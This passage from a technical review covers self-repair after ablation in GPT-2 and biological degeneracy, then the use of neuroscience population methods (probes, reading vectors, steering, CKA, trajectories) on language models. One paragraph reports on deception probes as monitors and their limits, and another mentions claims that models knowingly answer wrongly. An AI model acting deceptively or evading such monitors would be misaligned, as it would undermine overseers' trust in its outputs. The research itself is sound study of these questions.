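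### Finding heads that matter after an ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) introduced a way to find backups without knowing in advance which heads they are. It measures how much the model's output distribution changes when one head is removed, first in the intact model and then in a model that has already lost a chosen set of primary heads. Heads rank by the difference,

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid \text{primary heads removed}) - E(u \mid \text{intact model}),$$

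where $E$ is the size of the change that removing head $u$ causes. An irrelevant head scores about zero, and so does a head that matters equally in both conditions.

The team tested this on the Mary and John task. In the intact model, the correct name's score exceeded the other name's by 2.57. Removing all three name movers reduced this margin by only 0.28. The direct contributions of the heads changed far more than that:

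| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The known backups therefore provide only about half of the compensation. The rest comes from heads whose combined effect changed from working against the correct name to slightly favoring it.

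With zero ablation, ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.941 for recovering the eight backup heads, where chance is 0.5. The best standard measure of a head's importance in the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal scored 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing each head's effect before and after.

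The ranking also depended on which heads the team removed first. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

The next experiment removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight top-ranked heads fixed instead, only four of which were known backups, lowered the margin by 0.90. The method therefore found heads that contribute to the repair but are missing from the original list. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Growth was positively correlated with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

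### How a standing counterweight can look like repair

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued instead that no component switches on after an ablation. They proposed that later components already counteract the one researchers remove, and that removing it lifts this opposition.

Suppose a core component adds 3 to the correct token's score, and a later component subtracts 0.4 times whatever the core adds. The later component then subtracts 1.2, leaving a score of 1.8. If the core is removed, both contributions become 0 and so does the score. The score has fallen by only 1.8, although the core's direct effect was 3, so the formula gives −1.8 − (−3) = 1.2 of self-repair even though no component has taken over the core's job.

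The same formula gives the same number for two kinds of real backup. A graded backup adds 0.4 for every unit by which the core's contribution falls short of its usual 3. A switched backup adds nothing until the core's contribution falls below 1, then adds 1.2. Both add 1.2 when the core contributes nothing.

| | Counterweight | Graded backup | Switched backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
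| Core at half strength | 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 | 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| Core removed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 |
| Self-repair | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An experimenter can identify a switched backup by weakening the core gradually instead of removing it all at once. To tell a counterweight from a graded backup, the experimenter has to look at what the later component does in the intact model.

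Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the core in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false twin that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team set these core neurons to a series of values, or doses, labelled $\lambda$. A neuron has its normal value at $\lambda = 1$, its value from the twin statement at $\lambda = -1$, and the midpoint of the two at $\lambda = 0$.

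Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses on this scale, but researchers don't choose the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 for a true statement and 2 for its false twin, so the midpoint is 5. For the true statement, setting the activation to zero is a dose of about −1.67, which more than reverses the signal. For the false statement, zero is on the same side of the midpoint as the usual activation but further away, so the dose is about +1.67 and the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

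The team then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 neurons and other directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. For 68 of them, the slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero. Sixteen were relays, which contributed more when the core's signal was stronger. The other 52, which they call counterweights, had negative slopes. For example, one neuron in Gemma 2 has a slope of −0.73 and an intercept of −0.33 on true statements. It lowers the margin for the right verdict by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 when the core's signal is at its midpoint, and raises it by 0.40 when the signal is reversed.

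Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of a component's range, which is good evidence against an abrupt switch. The relationship may not be exactly straight, since a curve through the same three points predicted the contributions at the half doses better. Beyond a dose of −1 the responses levelled off, so the line describes only the range between a statement and its twin.

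Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because replacing a neuron's value with its value on a similar statement may barely shorten the residual stream vector.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They treated two of the name movers as the core and shifted their outputs towards those for the same sentence with the names swapped. Of the ten heads of the known circuit that lie in later layers, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of these seven were known backups. The steepest slope was −0.89, for head 7 in layer 10, which earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.13.

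*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backups as dormant until the name movers fail, but its data agree better with Ahmad and colleagues on this point. When the team weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the average damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This increase is nearly linear and starts above zero, so the backups were already contributing somewhat before the name movers were weakened and did not switch on suddenly.

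The backups seem to fit the graded pattern in the table above, rather than acting as counterweights in the ordinary sense. Removing one from the intact model lowers the margin on average, so they already support the correct name, and they support it more when the name movers are gone. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, so their term covers both graded backups and ordinary counterweights. A head with an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 would qualify, although it contributes 0.2 to the right answer in the intact model and 0.3 at the midpoint. "Released opposition" is a fair description of head 7 in layer 10, but it is misleading for most of the backups.

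Ranking by growth has the opposite weakness and puts a pure counterweight near the bottom, because a counterweight matters less once the core is gone. In the example, removing it changes the score by 1.2 before the ablation and by nothing afterwards. The two methods therefore disagree partly because they are sensitive to different kinds of component, and both kinds probably contribute to the repair in GPT-2 small.

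Two studies disagree about head 6 in layer 10. It is the main example of a backup in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. One possible reason is that the studies used different interventions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* set the heads' outputs to zero, which removes everything they write, whereas Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the names, which leaves whatever the outputs for the two versions of the sentence have in common. If a name mover also writes a signal that a name has already been copied, only zero ablation would remove that signal. Rushing and Nanda found indirect support for such signals in heads that contribute less when a copy of their own output is added to their input.

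An experiment on one set of prompts could settle most of this. Researchers would split each name mover's output into the part that depends on which name is correct and the part that doesn't, weaken each part separately in small steps, and record what every later head contributes. They would then remove the name movers while holding either the suppressing head or the backups at the outputs they had before the removal. Holding the suppressing head should undo most of the self-repair if it happens mainly because that head suppresses less, while holding the backups should undo most of it if they mainly take over the name movers' role.

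Rushing and Nanda's formula, applied to the margin, gives a total self-repair of −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24. In the existing experiment, freezing the backups removed 0.57 of this, or about a quarter, so counterweights could account for much of the rest. But other components may partly compensate for the frozen ones, so the shares of different groups need not add up to 100%.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

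Biologists call it redundancy when a system has copies of the same part, and degeneracy when structurally different parts can do the same job. Either can keep the system working when a part fails. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives the example of a boat. A second engine is redundant, while sails and oars are degenerate, because they have little in common except that both can move the boat, and each is useful in conditions where the other is not. *Degeneracy* adds that degenerate parts overlap only partially in function, whereas redundant parts are interchangeable.

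GPT-2's backup heads are degenerate in this sense. They have different weights from the name movers, and Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in ordinary text without ablation, so they aren't just spares. A pure counterweight is neither degenerate nor redundant, because it provides no second way to do what the core does. If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most self-repair, most of it has little to do with degeneracy.

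Neuroscientists also use the term "degeneracy" when different settings of the same circuit produce the same behaviour, usually in different animals. Their standard example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. It generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order.

*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, with different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties. Versions with very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* found a similar spread in a simpler model. In one of its collections, all the circuits fired in the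 same order with similar timing, but seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range.

A model may work with many parameter settings, but this doesn't prove that animals use them all. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models supports conclusions about real circuits. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports measurements from crustaceans in which many important parameters differed two- to sixfold. Real circuits therefore vary considerably, though perhaps less than the models.

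### Perturbations that expose hidden differences

Animals whose circuits behave alike under normal conditions can respond differently to a disturbance. Marder and her colleagues exposed crabs' pyloric circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All the circuits worked well under large changes, but extreme changes made the rhythm "crash" in ways that differed between animals.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, studied this in models of two neurons that inhibit each other and fire in alternation. They built 7,690 such circuits from cells with different mixtures of ion channels, keeping only those in which the two cells fired half a cycle apart. Then they strengthened or weakened one type of channel in 15 steps and measured how well the timing held up. The same change barely affected some circuits and severely disrupted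 others. Certain combinations of channels predicted whether a circuit would be stable, so its response also revealed something about settings the researchers had not measured. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in 100 models of the pyloric circuit itself, changes to the synapses did less harm than changes to the cells' own channels.

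This makes averages hard to interpret. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, imagines an imprecise machine that computes the square root of 4 and returns values near 2 half the time and near −2 the other half. The average is close to 0, far from either answer. Likewise, if blocking an ion channel stops the rhythm in some animals and does nothing in others, the average effect describes neither group.

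Copies of a language model have identical weights, so researchers who ablate a head don't have to account for differences between individuals. They do have to account for variation between prompts. In Rushing and Nanda's results, averages hid large differences between tokens for the same head, and a mean dose can be near zero because large positive and negative doses cancel out.

### A silenced brain area and two speeds of recovery

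Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seem to accumulate evidence about moving dots, yet some researchers silenced the area and saw little or no effect on monkeys' decisions. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that other neurons had made up for the loss, so in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* they silenced a larger part of the area and followed the monkeys' choices from trial to trial.

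Researchers silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in one half of the brain in four monkeys, using a drug in three and an engineered receptor in the fourth. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. During the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. The bias then faded, and in most sessions it had almost disappeared by 500 trials. In the three monkeys that received the drug, it was also weaker at the start of sessions on later days.

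Recordings showed that LIP's neurons remained silent throughout each session, so LIP hadn't recovered. In a simple test at the end, two of the monkeys chose between treats on either side and still neglected the affected side. The monkeys had therefore compensated on the task they were practising without recovering more generally. Jeurissen and colleagues don't know which neurons were responsible for the compensation. Candidates include the rest of LIP, its counterpart in the other half of the brain, and frontal areas with similar responses.

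A researcher who averaged over a whole session could have concluded that LIP plays no part in these decisions. Researchers could make the same mistake about a head whose ablation changes a model's answer very little. In the monkeys, the early trials show the loss before compensation sets in, but a transformer compensates within the forward pass, so researchers have to calculate direct effects or freeze later components instead.

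### How far the comparison goes

| | Self-repair in transformers | Compensation in monkeys | Degeneracy in crustaceans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Within one forward pass | Hundreds of trials, and again over days | Differences exist before any disturbance |
| Plasticity | None, as the weights stay fixed | Probably necessary | Probably maintains a working rhythm over the animal's life |
| Variation | None between copies, large between prompts | Size and speed of recovery differed among four animals | Two- to sixfold in many parameters |
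| Likely origin | By-product of training | General ability to reroute information | Regulation that preserves the output, not particular settings |

The monkeys' recovery is the least similar to self-repair, because it took practice and was specific to a task, whereas self-repair is the same on the thousandth ablation as on the first. The closest biological counterpart would be a faster form of compensation. Jeurissen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which monkeys compensated for the suppression of area MT within a single trial. That is nearer to the speed of a forward pass, although the brain still had time to send signals back and forth.

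Degeneracy and self-repair probably also have different origins. Bernard notes that degeneracy protects animals against unpredictable changes, so evolution could favour it. A deployed model never loses a head, so backup heads seem to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that parts of a network may occasionally break during training, which would favour networks that can work without them. Rushing and Nanda prefer the explanation that each layer improves the model's prediction of the next token. If an early head hasn't copied the name, the residual stream still indicates that a name is needed, and a later head that can copy names will do so. On this view, robustness is a side effect of dividing the work among layers. Their evidence is mixed, because the heads that copy repeated text don't seem to undergo self-repair.

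### Larger circuits or populations

Self-repair on the Mary and John task suggests that a purely circuit-based account can be compatible with networks surviving the removal of whole layers, although Zou and colleagues considered the two incompatible. Researchers can identify the heads that respond, measure how each one's contribution depends on the name movers, and observe the loss when they prevent a group of heads from responding. This is still a circuit explanation, with more parts than the original one.

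Adding the backups also makes the circuit behave more like the whole model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared how the margin responds to removing the name movers in the full model and in an isolated circuit. The responses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the published circuit, and 0.24 for the first circuit with the eight top-ranked heads added. A circuit that describes only the intact model is incomplete, because it leaves out connections whose effects are small until something fails.

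The case for circuits is weaker on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last MLP change slightly after an ablation, that these changes largely cancel out, and that the neurons that matter most vary from token to token. A list of the neurons involved in a repair would be long and apply to only one token. Normalisation fits a population explanation even better, because it depends on the length of the residual stream. Every component contributes to that length, so no particular head or neuron is responsible for the repair.

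Population explanations would gain more support if the model's whole state returned to its usual path after an ablation. The evidence so far mostly concerns the answer's score. McGrath and colleagues note that a later layer could restore that score without replacing the other information the ablated layer would have supplied.

A description of the rhythm applies to every crustacean, even though synapse strengths differ from one animal to the next. This is a good reason to put the population's dynamics first when studying these animals. It doesn't apply to a single model, because all copies of the model share the same weights, though it may apply across separately trained models. Even in crustaceans, researchers can't predict from the shared rhythm which animal's circuit will crash in the heat, so they need the settings of each circuit.

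## Neuroscience's population methods applied to language-model activations

Neuroscientists have methods for summarising the activity of many neurons at once, which let them describe the rhythm that crustaceans share even though their synapses differ. Interpretability researchers apply four groups of these methods to language models, where they can sometimes check the results against the weights.

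| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Activity for many stimuli, each with a label | A direction, and its accuracy on new stimuli |
| Similarity analysis | Activity of two systems for the same stimuli | A similarity score |
| Principal components and trajectories | A series of states in order | A curve in a few dimensions |
| Manifold dimension and capacity | A cloud of states for each category | A number of dimensions, or of categories a readout could separate |

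### Decoding with linear probes

A linear probe is a linear readout applied to a model's activations. Researchers fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for activation vectors $x$ with one label and negative for those with the other. They then have to test the probe on new stimuli, because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred examples.

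Decoding from a brain assumes that some downstream area could form the same weighted sum as the decoder, which experimenters usually can't check. The assumption is more realistic for a transformer, where every attention head and MLP neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the normalised residual stream. But the model may not use the probe's weights. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) therefore uses "represented" to mean only that a linear classifier can recover the information, which falls well short of what Barack and Krakauer require of a representation. Its probe scored 66.7% at sorting words in an utterance into three levels of emphasis, and recovered information that the model didn't report when asked.

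Brain recordings are noisy, so neuroscientists worry about having too few trials. Language-model activations don't have this noise, but a prompt's wording can reveal its label. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, using prompts in which alarming words appear in both classes. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. The probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of classifiers given only the text. On prompts from other sources the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

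Some deception probes separate deceptive from honest responses with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that they partly respond to scenarios about deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that a single universal probe improved AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is closer to an upper limit. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that comparisons between probes and monitors that read only text have given mixed results.

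### Computing and testing a reading vector

Zou and colleagues find a direction for a concept by comparing pairs of prompts. For honesty, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. They give the model the same text twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest.
2. At matching tokens, they record the activations $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ and compute the difference $a_i^+ - a_i^-$.
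3. They reverse the sign of every second difference and take the first principal component of the results. This is the reading vector $v$.
4. They score a new text by the dot product $v \cdot x$.

The sign reversal matters because principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average. Suppose four differences are (4, 1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −1), where the first coordinate reflects honesty and the second is irrelevant. Subtracting their average, (4, 0), removes honesty, so PCA returns the second axis. Reversing the second and fourth differences gives (4, 1), (−4, −1), (4, −1) and (−4, 1). These average to zero, so PCA returns the first axis. A simpler method, difference in means, skips PCA and uses the average of the original differences.

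Zou and colleagues propose four kinds of test:

- Correlation: the score should predict the concept on new texts, including texts of a different kind.
- Manipulation: adding $v$ to the activations or subtracting it should change the behaviour.
- Termination: removing the component along $v$, by replacing $x$ with $x - \frac{x \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}v$, should impair the behaviour.
- Recovery: putting that component back should restore it.

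On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three Llama 2 models averaged 32.3% accuracy under the standard scoring method and 47.2% when asked to rate how true each answer was. Reading vectors computed from the models' activations picked the right answer 57% to 61% of the time. Zou and colleagues attribute much of the gap to dishonesty, meaning that the models knowingly gave wrong answers. The result supports a weaker claim, that the activations contained information about the right answer that the models' answers didn't reflect.

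### How steering compares with prompting

Steering changes a model's behaviour by manipulating its activations. The obvious alternative is to ask the model for the behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. They tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and whether it could make a model's answers express the concept. A judge model scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, on relevance and on fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three.

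| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The best directions detected concepts slightly better than prompting did, but only about 0.03 better than counting words, and they were far worse than prompting at steering. Wu and colleagues also tested Zou and colleagues' method, which takes the principal component of paired differences. However, they paired examples at random, whereas Zou and colleagues recommend pairs that differ only in the concept. The method's low scores therefore don't show how well it would do with carefully paired prompts.

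A probe can detect a concept well but steer badly. Suppose a concept adds $c$ to the first coordinate of the activations, while something unrelated adds $n$ to both coordinates, so that $x = (c + n,\, n)$. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels $n$. But adding (1, −1) to the activations also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. Difference in means gives (1, 0), which is the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

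Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompting changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while most steering methods add the same vector at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate prompting by adding $\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\,z$, so the strength along a direction $z$ depends on the current activation $x$. Applied at every layer of the larger Gemma model, it scored 1.120 on AxBench, against 1.075 for prompting and 0.322 for difference in means. But on formatting instructions, their best version reached 71.9% accuracy in the same model, against 85.7% for prompting. They suspect that one direction per layer isn't enough for some of these instructions.

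A method can also score higher while causing damage elsewhere. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including this one, and measured side effects on knowledge, reasoning, safety and language quality. No activation method expressed the concepts better than prompting without causing more side effects overall. One of the paper's controls is especially useful for reading vectors. It shuffles the labels before computing a difference in means, which gives a direction of the same kind without the concept.

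Steering does better in some settings. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that it could match or beat prompting for broad behaviours but fell behind as requests became more specific. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Steering's low scores mainly show that adding one fixed vector is a crude way to change behaviour. Strong steering can also push activations outside their natural range, as the patching experiments did. Prompting works through the activations too, so its success isn't evidence against population explanations.

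### Similar geometry without similar computation

Neuroscientists can't match neurons one to one between a monkey and a person, so they compare how each brain arranges the same stimuli. In representational similarity analysis, they calculate how similar the responses to every pair of stimuli are and then compare the resulting tables. A common version for neural networks is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two systems' responses to the same $n$ stimuli, with each column's average subtracted, then

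$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if either system's space rotates. This suits the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special meaning.

The method assumes that a few very large coordinates don't determine the distances. Suppose two activation vectors share one coordinate of 64, and their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated and have a typical size of 1. Their cosine similarity is about 0.5, all of it from the shared coordinate. Subtracting each coordinate's average solves this if the large coordinate is constant. If it varies, researchers can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, as Tsatsos did before fitting his probes. But the result then depends on the choice of coordinates,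 so the results with and without this scaling are both worth reporting.

CKA also needs many stimuli. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with $d$ coordinates and $n$ stimuli, it is about $d/(n + d)$, which is 0.98 for 4,096 coordinates and 100 stimuli. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found this kind of false similarity and showed that a corrected formula largely removes it. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), the similarity between programming languages in CodeLlama-7B correlated with their relative length in tokens at 0.85 when measured by cosine and at −0.35 when measured by CKA on the same 164 problems.

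Even a perfect CKA score is weak evidence that two networks perform the same computation. If two networks place four inputs at the corners of the same square, their CKA is 1. But if one network outputs the sign of the first coordinate and the other the sign of the second, they disagree on half the inputs. Conversely, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA whose outputs remained very similar.

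Predicting brain activity from a language model's activations doesn't show that the brain and the model use the same procedure. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used regression to make such predictions for 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. The predictions worked in all three languages, but their pattern across the brain hardly changed from one model layer to another. Activations that took context into account didn't consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word vectors. The predictions may succeed simply because both systems carry information about word meanings.

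### Random walks that look like trajectories

To plot a trajectory, researchers list a system's states in order, apply PCA, and draw the path along the first two or three components. With brain data, they order the states by time, and the path is smooth because activity changes gradually. For a transformer, they may order the states by layer. Each layer adds to the existing activations, which also makes the path smooth, so a smooth path can appear in either system without an interesting computation.

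A random walk shows how misleading the plots can be. Suppose a state takes $T$ steps of equal length in random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA depends only on these distances. After $t$ steps, the position along the $k$-th principal component is proportional to

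$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right), \quad \text{with a share of about } \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2} \text{ of the variance.}$$

The first three components hold 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. The first two trace a parabola because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. A random walk therefore produces a smooth arc that seems to occupy very few dimensions.

A common control, used to test the rotations reported in Llama, is to shuffle the order of the layers. But the random walk would also pass this test. In a walk of 64 states with steps of length 1, the squared distance between neighbours is 1 before shuffling and averages about 21.7 afterwards. The difference shows only that the original states had an order, which is true of any residual stream, even before training. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) describes a related problem in studies of how tightly categories cluster, where a comparison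 with shuffled data can reflect uneven variance and the clustering algorithm rather than meaning.

Better controls keep the gradual changes and remove the computation that researchers claim to have found:

- Random walks with the same step lengths as the model, and ideally the same variation in each direction.
- Paths assembled from different texts, with the first layer's update from one text, the second layer's from another, and so on. These keep what each layer typically writes but break the link between layers.
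- The same architecture with random weights. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) used this control for probes.
- Interventions that move the state along the path and test whether the output changes as predicted.

The random walk is also a benchmark for curves that track something other than time or depth. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) averaged activations for each number of characters since the last line break, up to 149, and applied PCA. The first three components explained 97.1% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B and 78.8% in GPT-2. A random walk gives about 83%, so only Llama's curve is more compact than a random walk.

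### Manifold dimension and capacity

Researchers can also measure how many dimensions a set of states occupies, for example with the participation ratio. Manifold capacity measures how many categories a linear readout could separate into two randomly assigned groups.

When each category is a single point, a readout with $N$ adjustable weights can learn half of all possible groupings of $P = 2N$ points. In the exclusive-or example, the square has four points and the readout has three weights, counting the threshold. Four points is below the limit of $2N = 6$, and the readout can learn 14 of the 16 groupings.

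A real category is a cloud of states, all of which need the same label. Suppose each cloud extends without limit in $D$ directions. The readout then has to ignore all $PD$ of these directions, which leaves $N - PD$ weights, and

$$P = 2(N - PD), \quad \text{so} \quad P = \frac{2N}{1 + 2D}.$$

With 4,096 weights, the limit is 8,192 categories if each category is a single point, and about 390 if each is a cloud that extends infinitely in ten directions. For clouds of limited size, the limit is between these two numbers.

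When researchers apply these methods to brain data, they assume that the recorded neurons are representative and that noise between trials hasn't enlarged the clouds of data points. Neither assumption is a problem in a transformer, but the clouds depend on which texts the researchers choose. Capacity also describes what some readout could learn, while a trained model's readouts are fixed.

Differences in the number of dimensions can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* reports an error in its earlier version, which found that clustering within categories improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. The largest model has eight times as many dimensions, and the measure changed with the square of that number, so a factor of 64 came from the dimensions alone.

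### How a model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) gives the fullest account of a population geometry that a language model uses. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. In one prompt, lines hold about 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line before "aluminum".

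Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components explained 95% of their variance. That percentage is not strong evidence by itself, because six components would explain about 91% of the variance in a random walk with 150 states. The weights and interventions provide stronger evidence.

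To detect the end of a line, an attention head has to compare the current count $i$ with the line width $k$, which the model stores at earlier line breaks. A simplified version places both numbers on a circle, at angles $\omega i$ and $\omega k$. If the head's weights rotate one circle relative to the other by $\omega\varepsilon$, the match between them is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

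which is largest when $i = k - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the head attends most strongly to the earlier line break when five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored each number as a length along one line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak at the right place.

One circle isn't precise enough. If each character turns it by 2°, being off by one character lowers the match only from 1 to 0.9994. A second circle that turns by 20° per character lowers it to 0.94, but repeats every 18 characters. Together, the two circles give a sharp peak in one place and weaker peaks elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in the model and showed that such ripples arise whenever many distinguishable values have to fit into a few dimensions.

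The researchers tested this account on the head's weights. They trained probes for each count and each line width, then passed the probes' directions through the head's query and key matrices. Before this transformation, in the residual stream, each count's direction best matched that of the equal line width, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, each line width best matched a slightly smaller count, with a similarity close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

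The model uses several of these heads with different offsets. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of three heads' outputs separates them. Later, the model stores the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't, and it predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91.

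The curve itself also comes from several heads, as each important first-layer head contributes roughly a straight line and the lines add up to a curve. The heads estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Five first-layer heads predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across two layers raised this to 0.97.

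Three interventions support the account:

- Removing the curve's subspace greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size was the control.
- Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, within only six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.
- Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in files that record changes to code. Gurnee and colleagues inserted these characters into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, which distracted the heads and disrupted the line break. Most of 180 other two-character sequences had only a moderate effect.

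Results from other models partly support this finding. Sinii and Balagansky could read the count from Llama 3.1 8B with an $R^2$ of 0.791 and from Gemma 2 9B with 0.868, but from GPT-2 with only 0.363. GPT-2 models also predicted at most 19.7% of line breaks, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410M. These results are correlations, and the layers where the count was clearest came later than in Claude. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* adds causal evidence from a small model, where removing the count's subspace had no effect early in training but mattered once the curve had formed.

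### Whether the features and the curve compete

Gurnee and colleagues also described the count with ten sparse features, each active over a range of counts, much as place cells fire at particular locations. The ranges overlap, so two or three active features locate a point on the curve. The features and the curve describe the same activations, apart from reconstruction error. A circuit of features can represent the head's rotation as a long list of connections, one for each combination of count and line width. The rotation is a much shorter description and shows why the same head works for every line width.

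The team found the features first. They initially tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, but they were looking for the wrong quantities, partly because they didn't expect the model to store line width only at line breaks. An attribution graph showed them the right ones. The approach may be harder to repeat for a concept like honesty, which has no number researchers can use to order the states.

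The two descriptions also led to different predictions. The team correctly predicted from the geometry of one boundary head that there had to be others, because a single head couldn't produce enough curvature. They arrived at the "@@" illusion by studying where particular heads attend, and nobody could have worked it out from the shape of the curve. For this task, the population and circuit explanations are compatible, and which should come first depends on whether one wants to know why the method works for any line width or what will make it fail.

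## Objective, architecture and learning rule as an explanation of a trained network

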